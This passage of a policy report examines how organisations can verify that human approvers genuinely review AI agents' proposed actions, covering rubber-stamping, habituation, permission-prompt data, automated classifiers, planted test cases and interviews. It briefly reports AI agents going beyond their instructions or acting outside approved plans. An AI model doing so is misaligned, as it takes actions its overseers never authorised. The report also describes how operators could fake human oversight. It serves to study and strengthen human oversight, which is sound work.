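Supervised questioning restores much of the lost evidence, because people who don't understand the work have to answer without help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Auditors would choose a piece of work and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone who hadn't understood the work to catch up.

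The staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, in a meeting that might last up to ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyze it or produce answers. Auditors can go beyond their prepared questions to follow up on a weak reply, and rehearsed or AI-generated responses don't count. For Chen's wire, ten minutes would probably be enough. The questioner should be in the same room as Chen, because on a video call Chen could read answers from a second screen.

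Supervision doesn't solve the problem of timing. A verifier wants to know what Chen understood when signing. A month later, a careful controller may have forgotten the wire, while a quick-witted one who never read the request can work out the answers from the file. Bodkin and colleagues ask staff to disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, and have auditors look for documents from when the work was done.

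The written reason is weak evidence on its own, but it is also useful in questioning. Chen signed it before the wire went out, so a questioner can ask what Chen meant by it and what Chen looked at. Someone who pasted the text will find it harder to defend than someone who wrote it. Stephan's affidavits were useful to Cox in the same way.

Because interviews take time, an operator can only sample approvals. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if Chen fails to understand a quarter of the approvals, 17 randomly chosen interviews have a 99% chance of including at least one of those. At ten minutes each, the interviews take just under three hours of Chen's time. If Chen fails to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 interviews, or fifteen hours. Good results are evidence about Chen's habits over those months, but only indirect evidence about any wire that nobody asked about.

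People may also be more careful if they know they could be interviewed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

Two features of the audits need to change when they are used for approvals. First, a team passes if at least one member can answer each question, which is too lenient when the claim is that Chen personally understood. Second, Bodkin and colleagues want no disciplinary consequences, so that people speak freely. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a company may not be able to promise it to someone who approved a fraudulent wire. Bodkin and colleagues also tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language, since a nervous controller can understand a payment but explain it badly.

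### Understanding as a disposition

Even a flawless interview would not put Chen's understanding into the record. Understanding the wire means, roughly, being disposed to answer and act correctly across many cases. Chen would notice if the account number were different, recognize a second copy of the invoice as a duplicate, and know whom to call if the supplier denied sending it. Like the fragility of a glass, understanding is a fact about what would happen in situations that mostly never arise.

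A test covers a finite number of cases, so someone could answer every question on it correctly and still get the next one wrong. Inferring understanding from correct answers is therefore inductive, however many questions the tester asks. A signature can cover only the answers Chen gave, not the ones Chen would have given to other questions, so it can preserve evidence of Chen's understanding but can't prove it.

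Courts and examiners infer understanding from such evidence every day. Regulators license pilots and nuclear plant operators after a limited number of questions and exercises, and the licenses aren't worthless just because the examiner could have asked more. So the argument rules out proof of understanding, but not very good evidence of it. An examiner's inference is strong when the candidate can't foresee the questions and a misunderstanding would probably show up in at least one of the answers.

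Those conditions are harder to meet for approvals. An examination tests a lasting ability, so hours of questions all bear on the same conclusion. An operator has to understand each wire transfer separately, and may have time for only two or three questions about it. Evidence that the operator is able to review transfers well is poor evidence that they paid attention to a particular one.

Courts often don't need to know what a signer understood, because a contract generally binds the person who signed it whether or not they read it. When a court does need to know, it looks beyond the signature to what the person did and wrote at the time, and lets an opposing lawyer ask questions the person hasn't seen in advance.

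## Arranging approvals so that people can deliberate

Tests and interviews can reveal that Jordan Chen didn't deliberate, but only after the operator has decided how many requests reach Chen, what they look like and what happens when Chen refuses one. These decisions matter because even honest, competent people rubber-stamp requests, sometimes with good reason.

### Why an honest superior approves without checking

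*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Chen has formal authority over the wire, but if Chen signs whatever agent-recon-7 proposes, the agent has real authority over it.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one project would be a disaster, so neither would pick at random. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite, which is worth α × B to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely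 their interests agree.

superior's payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her effort

The middle term represents rubber-stamping. A superior who knows nothing does best to accept the proposal, because it is beneficial on average, while refusing it gains her nothing and choosing for herself risks disaster.

The model also predicts how carefully she will check. An extra unit of E is worth B × (1 − e × α) to her, which is 75% of B if e and α are both 0.5, but about 10% of B if both are 0.95. So a rational approver checks an agent less as it gets better, without having become lazier.

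One assumption fits payments badly. In the basic model, even a self-serving proposal does the superior no harm, whereas a fraudulent wire loses the whole sum. A simple calculation takes account of this. If reading a request reveals every fraud, reading is worthwhile when:

share of bad requests × loss from a bad one > cost of reading

Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and a controller's time costs $60 an hour. Reading for three minutes and 35 seconds, as in the sample wire, costs about $3.60. The expected loss on a $500 payment is 50 cents, so the company would save money if Chen approved it unread. On the $2.4 million wire the expected loss is $2,400, so Chen should read for as long as necessary. But both requests may arrive in the same queue and look much the same. Chen also has to do the reading, while the company bears any loss.

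Overload makes this worse, since each minute spent on one request is taken from another. Aghion and Tirole nevertheless find that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates try harder to find good projects when their superiors seldom overrule them. That conclusion probably doesn't apply to Chen, because everyone knows in advance that a wire to a thief's account is wrong. Aghion and Tirole point out that the effect reverses in such cases, as with embezzlement, because more checking makes the subordinate behave better.

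Urgency has a similar effect to overload. When little time is left, the superior investigates briefly or not at all. A subordinate with a self-serving project may therefore gain by submitting it late, so a request that arrives just before a deadline deserves more attention than usual.

### Habituation

People also respond less to something the more often they see it, which is called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centers after only the second exposure to a security warning.

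As a warning becomes familiar, people pay less attention to it and also respond to it less safely. In one field experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at first but only 64% by the end. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms.

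These students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, so cutting Chen's queue to five requests a day may not prevent habituation, although it leaves more time for each request.

In the experiment, students rejected more of the risky apps after a break of a day or more. When the warning kept changing its appearance, the rejection rate fell only to 76%, compared with 55% when it always looked the same. An approval card could vary in the same way, but Chen finds the account number faster if it is always in the same place, and a card with no fixed look is easier to counterfeit.

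Evidence from people reviewing AI agents' work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the rise wasn't due to general leniency.

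Reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the agents' code got better, which would be a sensible response. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality and concede that they can't rule out improvement. Planting defects in the code would have shown which explanation was right. They suggest rotating reviewers and having someone inspect long runs of approvals, but they tested neither.

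### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. However, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad, such as allowing anything that runs through Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports of trouble with agents, and that some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of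 prompts per session.

Rejection rates depend on how many proposals deserve rejection as well as on how carefully people review them, so the thirteenfold gap between plans and permissions doesn't mean that people scrutinize plans thirteen times as hard. Plans probably deserve rejection more often, because a user can dislike a safe plan. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, while refusing a command interrupts work the user has already agreed to. The experiment with 1,053 testers, who missed most of the planted commands, is better evidence of careless approval.

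The gap does show that these users are willing to say no. They may also have more information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information, while the typical permission prompt is a raw command on a single line. This is a reason to ask for approval earlier, when the agent presents its plan, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also suggests. But the agent may then do something the plan never mentioned, so software needs to compare its actions with the approved plan.

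### Fewer signatures and more rules

Schrock's advice to reserve signatures for rare, weighty actions fits the calculation above, since reading a request is worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeds the cost of reading it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes sorting actions into those that proceed automatically, those that need approval and those that are never allowed. It also recommends making mistakes reversible, so that people don't have to catch everything beforehand. For example, a company could hold payments to new suppliers for a day, to give itself time to cancel a bad one without adding to Chen's queue.

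Rules help only if they settle some of the decisions. Yan's experiment had three groups. The first decided on all 18 of the imaginary assistant's actions, the second saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, and the third wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Approved every action | Approved flagged actions | Wrote own rules |
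|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules did worst, and the time they saved compared with approving everything could be due to chance. They did worst mostly because they had put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead were covered by an "allow" rule. All three groups felt about equally in control.

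It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much when asked. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel protected. They also saw only the excessive actions that their own rules had sent back to them, so the groups weren't answering quite the same questions. Still, choosing "ask" looks cautious but only postpones the decision. A rule that blocks every payment to an unverified account gives more protection than one that refers such payments to Chen, who may approve them.

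Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and offer to turn them into a narrower rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A system that learned from those approvals would make the rubber-stamping permanent, so someone should examine a sample of the approved requests before making the rule.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

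If Chen works from the invoice before seeing the proposed wire, both the decision and the evidence for it may improve. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in two experiments where people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they received it before making their own judgment.

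When the AI is better than the person, someone who judges first can hold on to a mistake even after seeing the AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. They rejected the AI's advice in 104 cases and were right in only 33 of them. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't measure the benefit of judging first.

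This drawback is probably acceptable for approvals, because a controller who refuses a sound payment usually only delays it, whereas a clinician who wrongly overrules the AI gives a wrong diagnosis.

### Two approvers

A second approver provides another chance for someone to examine a bad request, but this can help less than expected. Aghion and Tirole explain that when several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate, partly because another may do it.

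Their formula for equal partners shows how large the loss can be. Suppose one controller, working alone, finds it worthwhile to get to the bottom of half of all requests, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The middle column is the share of requests that each controller investigates fully, and the last is the share that at least one of them does:

| Arrangement | Each controller | At least one |
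|---|---|---|
| One controller | 50% | 50% |
| Two who split the stakes | 20% | 36% |
| Two who each carry the full stakes | 33% | 56% |
| Two who each work as hard as if alone | 50% | 75% |

Two controllers who share responsibility do worse here than one. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result can reverse if extra effort gets harder steeply enough, because two people doing a little each then achieve more than one person doing a lot. Real approvers may also take pride in their work. But the table suggests that a company should make each approver answer for the whole decision, and should keep each from learning the other's decision, and preferably the other's identity, before signing.

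Even then, two people with the same training and the same screen tend to overlook the same things, as the earlier experiments with paired searchers suggest. The company could give them different work, such as having one check the invoice and the other phone the supplier, or pick them from departments with different interests. Aghion and Tirole note that a conflict of interest among superiors may make each keener to become informed instead of relying on the others. The conflict also makes a veto more likely, so sound payments will take longer.

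### Time and the freedom to refuse

Refusing should be as easy as approving. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong figures.

Many approval systems make refusing more work than approving. Utah's warrant software asks judges for a reason when they deny an application, and a controller who refuses a wire may have to fill in a form and explain the delay to an annoyed colleague. An operator could require a reason for approvals too, or let the approver refuse with one tap and leave the follow-up to someone else.

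Chen also needs a way to say "I can't tell". According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly corrected this. A third button that sends the request to a colleague with more information would at least make this easy to admit, though an overloaded approver could use it to get rid of work.

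The evidence for protecting review time is less direct. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had little time to decide. If a proper review takes ten minutes and Chen has two uninterrupted hours a day, the limit is twelve requests. The company then has to decide whether to delay the thirteenth, which will lead suppliers to complain, or have Chen squeeze it in, which defeats the purpose of the limit.

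### Does signing make people more careful?

People seem likely to take more care over a decision that carries their name, and some evidence on accountability supports this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people accountable for accuracy relied less on automation and made fewer errors from following bad recommendations. Rewarding accuracy had a similar effect in the 2026 study, but Beck and colleagues found that bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference.

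Accountability in such experiments means expecting someone to judge the result, and a signature alone doesn't create that expectation. The best-known evidence that signing changes behavior has also been discredited. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. In one of their studies, customers of a car insurer who signed first declared about 10% more miles. In 2020, the original team and others published six further studies, including a large repeat of one of the laboratory experiments, and found no effect. The blog Data Colada published evidence of fabrication in the insurance data in August 2021, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

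The failed replications compared two positions for a signature, and everybody signed. They therefore don't show that signing is no better than not signing, and they measured honesty, not attention. But the 2012 result is no longer a reason to expect care from a signature, and the robo-signing affidavits also suggest that a signature doesn't ensure care. An operator that wants the benefit of accountability should tell Chen that someone will review a random sample of approvals, and make sure that happens.

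### The approver who takes the blame

A signature can also harm the person who gives it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This person protects the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Chen would fit the description after a month of approving a request every twenty seconds. The company chose how many requests Chen had to review, and the agent had the real authority, but the record shows Chen's name beside every payment. Better cryptography strengthens the case against Chen by making it harder to argue that someone else signed, but it adds no evidence about who made careful review impossible.

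This criticism of how companies use named approvers doesn't show that naming them is a mistake. Someone has to be answerable, and it is fair to hold an approver answerable if they had time, information and the freedom to refuse. The company could make the record fairer by having the manager who sets the workload sign for that decision too. Any objection Chen has made to the volume belongs in the same record.

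### Replacing routine approval with automated checks

If people approve nearly everything, a company could let software do the checking. Anthropic did this with auto mode, the classifier that caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and because an AI model graded the harm.

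The classifier's errors are a reason not to replace human approvers with it. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Human approval is supposed to supply that consent, so software that has to infer it is weakest where the approver is hardest to replace. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

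Much of the disagreement is over the word "careful". The classifier is worse than an ideal approver but much better than one who clicks through hundreds of prompts. For routine actions, the realistic alternative is the approver who clicks through, so the case for automation seems strong. When a company has only a handful of large wires to approve each week, it can give them something close to ideal review.

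Automated flagging and human review are hard to combine well. The model in Yan's experiment flagged all seven excessive actions and only three necessary ones. The people who then reviewed the flagged actions approved 46% of the excessive ones. If the model's flags had been final, all the excessive actions would have been blocked, along with three necessary ones. Sending flagged cases to a person makes sense only if that person has information the software lacks, or has time to find it.

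### Signing the policy

Once rules and classifiers handle most requests, Chen's signature attests to approval of a policy, such as automatic payment of up to $5,000 to suppliers on a list, and not of each payment. The record of each payment should identify the exact version of the policy and the check that let the payment through.

Approving a policy gives Chen a much better chance to deliberate. Two hours spent on a rule that covers 10,000 payments is a real review, while spreading that time over the payments would allow 0.7 seconds each. To review the policy, Chen needs different information, mainly how often the check fails. If 1% of the payments are bad and the check misses 17% of those, about 17 bad payments will go through. An approver who knows this when signing has accepted those losses in advance, but signing without asking for the failure rate amounts to rubber-stamping all 10,000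 payments.

The approval also goes out of date. A new version of the agent may fail in ways that the old figures don't cover, and thieves who learn of the $5,000 limit will ask for $4,900. The policy should therefore expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the operator replaces the agent or the classifier. Before signing again, Chen should see a sample of the payments that went through under the old policy, including any that turned out to be bad.

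## Showing the record to a regulator or a rival

The report so far mostly concerns an operator who wants to know whether Jordan Chen was paying attention. An operator may instead know that no approver is paying attention and want a regulator or competitor to believe otherwise. Because this operator runs the approval software, writes the policies and pays the approvers, the regulator or competitor has to discount any evidence the operator could have produced without a person making the decisions.

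### Why a rival cares

Human review takes time, and it matters more as machines speed up everything around it. Suppose people do a share h of some job and machines do the rest k times faster than before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

If machines do 95% of a job a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about 17 times faster. Dropping the remaining 5% would make it about 100 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Pistillo and colleagues apply to AI companies that use agents to develop their next models. They quote Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that stopped waiting could finish those sessions in a fifth of the time, though some of the waiting is probably for new instructions, which it couldn't skip.

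A company that reviews carefully will lose ground to a rival that only pretends to, and if it suspects the rival is pretending, it has a reason to start pretending too. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes the same problem among states. A country that fears others are secretly keeping banned weapons has a motive to keep some itself, even if it signed the treaty in good faith.

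A regulator can usually order a company to open its files, but a rival can see only what an agreement allows. The agreement therefore has to define what counts as proof.

### The 2013 proposal for weapons

Arms-control researchers worked on this problem well before AI agents made payments. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a treaty that would ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own but allow remotely controlled drones. The same drone could be either, depending on its software. Armed forces would find an inspection of that software far too intrusive, and Altmann later added that they could upload another version as soon as the inspectors left.

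Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted to check after an attack whether a person had ordered it:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The record also contains codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, possibly stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. A device at the control station computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open to everyone.
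3. The control station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If someone questions an attack, the state produces the record, and the inspectors check it against the hash they already hold. The state can choose which details to reveal.

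This would be good evidence that the record hadn't changed since the attack, that the order came before the shot, and that the control station was in contact with the weapon. It would be weaker evidence about who gave the order. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they promise only a trail that is hard to forge. A hash also wouldn't reveal whether a video was staged.

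The proposal requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire. Because the record includes what was on the screen, inspectors could check whether that information was available. If the operator saw only a blurred shape in a box labeled "hostile", they could not have made the required judgment. But a clear picture shows only that the operator had the chance to make it, so one who fires whenever the software highlights a target would still leave flawless records.

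The scheme also leaves no record when an operator studies a target and holds fire, because it creates a record only when there is an order to attack. Inspectors therefore couldn't work out how often people reject the software's suggestions, let alone how often they reject incorrect ones. Sealing the refusals too would be an easy improvement.

Altmann's 2024 version adds that inspectors could pick attacks at random or challenge suspicious ones. They would wait months before doing so, so that the records no longer help an enemy. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. But he writes that the concept still needs development and testing, and that researchers have to study systematically how a state might cheat.

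### Evidence the operator doesn't supply

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) looks for signs of autonomy that don't depend on a state's records. One sign is a weapon reacting faster than any person could. Another is hundreds of drones adapting to events together when no plausible number of operators could be steering them. Investigators can also take apart crashed drones. A drone that can't receive commands very probably acted on its own, while one without a specialized AI chip probably couldn't have. But Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

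These signs, like the ceiling on review time, can refute a claim of human control, but they can't show that anyone thought about a target. A state could defeat the speed test by making its weapons wait before firing, though it would give up much of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

Research on verifying rules for AI development mostly covers how to detect forbidden work, not how to check whether people are making the decisions. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods for the first task, some of which would also work for the second. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview a plant's staff, and the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also considers having five or more employees from different divisions attest that their company is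 complying. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, which is sensible for a rival government but excessive for Chen's employer.

Pistillo and colleagues come closest to measuring judgment. They want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run, and to report how many deliberately flawed proposals those people override. American clinical laboratories already face a similar test, in which they must process samples whose results only the regulator knows. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

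### A protocol for a distrustful verifier

The following procedure combines known methods, but nobody seems to have run it as a whole. It assumes that the operator has agreed to inspection, perhaps because its rivals have too.

1. The operator lists the decisions that people must make, and both sides agree on what would make a request bad. AI companies have published little of this. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which.
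2. An independent body enrolls the approvers' keys and keeps the log of requests, approvals and refusals. In Schrock's draft, each approval contains the hash of the log's most recent receipt, which makes it harder to remove an old receipt unnoticed.
3. Every day, the independent body publishes a checkpoint, a signed hash that commits it to every entry so far. The operator then can't get old entries rewritten after learning which ones interest the inspectors. Public logs of website certificates already work this way.
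4. The inspectors write the planted cases. Before the test, they publish a hash of each case together with the reason it deserves refusal. Here the commitment protects the operator, because the inspectors can't later leave out the cases that approvers caught. Planting cases and committing to them are both established methods, but giving the job to an outsider would be new for approvals of agents' actions.
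5. The planted cases arrive through the same channel as the agents' requests. Each contains a random authorization value that the executing system never issued, so that system would reject the approval even though nobody at the company knew the request was a test. The approval software must not be able to look up which values are genuine, or it could pick out the fakes. This step is the least tried, and the operator should rehearse it on a copy of its systems first.
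6. After a checkpoint, a random number from an outside service determines which approvals the inspectors will ask about, and they interview the approvers at short notice. Bodkin and colleagues have designed audits like this for AI research teams but have not yet tried them. In their design, auditors can't skip a randomly selected case, and the work goes on hold if the meeting doesn't happen in time.
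7. The inspectors report the catch rate with its uncertainty, and the share of ordinary requests that the approvers refused. If approvers caught 48 of 60 planted cases, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. The statistics are standard, though a narrower interval takes many more cases.

The inspectors should count a missing record as a failure. Otherwise, an operator that found an embarrassing approval in the sample would be better off losing it than showing it.

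A signed record gives no information about decisions that were never entered in it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) notes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that such a scheme governs only the actions an organization designates. Similarly, Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research.

### What it costs to fake each kind of evidence

An operator that cares only about money has no reason to fake human review if:

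cost of faking + (chance of getting caught × penalty) > savings from skipping review

The kinds of evidence differ mainly in the first term. The costs below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Evidence | What a dishonest operator would need | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, with the operator in charge of the directory | Extra keys under the approvers' names | Close to nothing |
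| Signatures, with an outsider in charge of the directory | Real people who touch their devices when told to | Low: a second or two of work per request |
| Sealed logs | Entries that are false from the start, since later changes would show | Low, but it takes planning |
| Plausible review times | Requests that wait before anyone signs | Low to moderate: each decision takes longer |
| Written reasons | An AI that writes them | Close to nothing |
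| Planted cases written by the outsider | Some way of finding bad requests among all the others | High: most of the cost of real checking |
| Interviews at short notice | Approvers who can explain any decision they signed | High: close to the cost of understanding the decisions |
| Staff who can safely report to the outsider | Silence from everyone who knows | Rises with the number of people involved |

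Someone who taps a key every two seconds can sign 1,800 requests an hour, so even with an honest directory, one employee could supply signatures for a very busy set of agents. Plausible review times are harder to supply, because holding a decision for ten minutes gives up some of the speed the operator wanted. But a thousand requests can wait at the same time, so the delay needn't reduce the number of decisions the operator gets through.

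A high catch rate on planted cases is hard to fake because the operator doesn't know which requests are planted, so it has to check them all. But it could do this with software that tells the approvers which requests to refuse. That might satisfy a regulator who only wants to stop bad payments. Under a treaty that requires people to decide, it would be the violation inspectors were looking for, and the high catch rate would not reveal it.

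Inspectors could test for this by having approvers handle some of their requests in a room without their own devices or software. Scher suggests similar controlled workplaces for researchers who might evade monitoring. If approvers caught 90% of planted cases at their desks but only 30% in the room, devices or software at their desks were probably doing the checking. A small drop would be weak evidence, since working in an unfamiliar room could also cause it.

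Whistleblowers may be the best evidence that a company is faking human review on a large scale, because everyone who approves on command knows about it. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A company with only two approvers, both well paid to keep quiet, would be much harder to expose.

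### Secrets, privacy and rehearsed approvers

Approval records contain information an operator has good reason to hide, such as prices, research plans or military tactics. The operator can hand over hashes of the records without revealing what they contain. Schrock's receipts also include a short proof that an entry belongs to the log, so the operator can reveal one approval and keep the others hidden.

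Problems arise when the operator decides what to redact. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company's automated research so far, redactions covered most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also removed from the scope partway through. An agreement could limit how many records an operator may withhold and count any withheld beyond that limit as failures.

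To plant test cases, inspectors have to know the business well enough to write a believable bad request, and a company won't teach its rival that much. A neutral body could plant the cases and give the rival only the results, but it needs some independence from the company it inspects. Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors may hesitate to report failures if they depend on the company for income or for continued access to its models.

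Approvers have their own interest in privacy. A catch rate measures one person's performance, and a leaked video of an operator's hands before an attack could endanger that operator. The independent body could keep the names, give the inspectors only codes, and confirm that each code belongs to a different person. Interviews reveal more, so the inspectors should publish results only for groups. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and warns that governments could misuse verification for surveillance or political repression.

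Staff can also train for the test. Some of this is welcome, because practice at finding every common kind of fraud makes approvers better. Preparation does harm when staff learn to recognize the inspectors' style, or when the company puts its best people on duty for inspection week. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection, though testing throughout the year and regularly changing who writes the cases would help.

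The approvers' record on real bad requests is a check on their record with planted ones. Suppose they refuse 90% of the planted requests but refused only eight of the 20 real bad requests that came to light during the year. Their true refusal rate for real bad requests is probably below 40%, because some of the ones they approved will never come to light. The planted requests must then be either recognizable as tests or easier to catch than real bad requests.

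### What the pledges of 2026 ask for

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 30, 2026) reports Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, two of which bear on human control. Under one, AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Under the other, independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.

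Being able to step in is different from making the decisions. A company might well satisfy the guardrail if its staff could stop any agent but never looked closely enough to see a reason to. The independent experts could in principle ask for catch rates and interviews, but the statement doesn't specify what they would examine or what result would count as failure. A political announcement wouldn't usually include such details. The government says its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and a requirement for evidence would belong in those standards.

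The companies' own promises have a similar gap. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but neither commitment includes testing whether the staff understand the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies could survey their staff about how much oversight they exercise when AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. Such a survey would be easy to start, but it relies on people's estimates of their own diligence. The Utah judges' surprise at their review times suggests that these estimates are too generous.

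Governments have discussed human control of weapons for much longer, with little result. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Altmann thinks that political will is the main obstacle and that the technical side of his scheme is comparatively easy. He may be right that it is easy to prove somebody gave the order, but his scheme does not test whether that person would have refused a bad target.

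*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that current AI commitments focus on self-verification and argues that military uses need checking by several parties. The same seems true wherever a competitor gains by cheating. A pledge that two rivals could hold each other to would have to specify which decisions are reserved for people, what share of planted bad cases reviewers must catch, who plants those cases, and what the penalty is for falling short.
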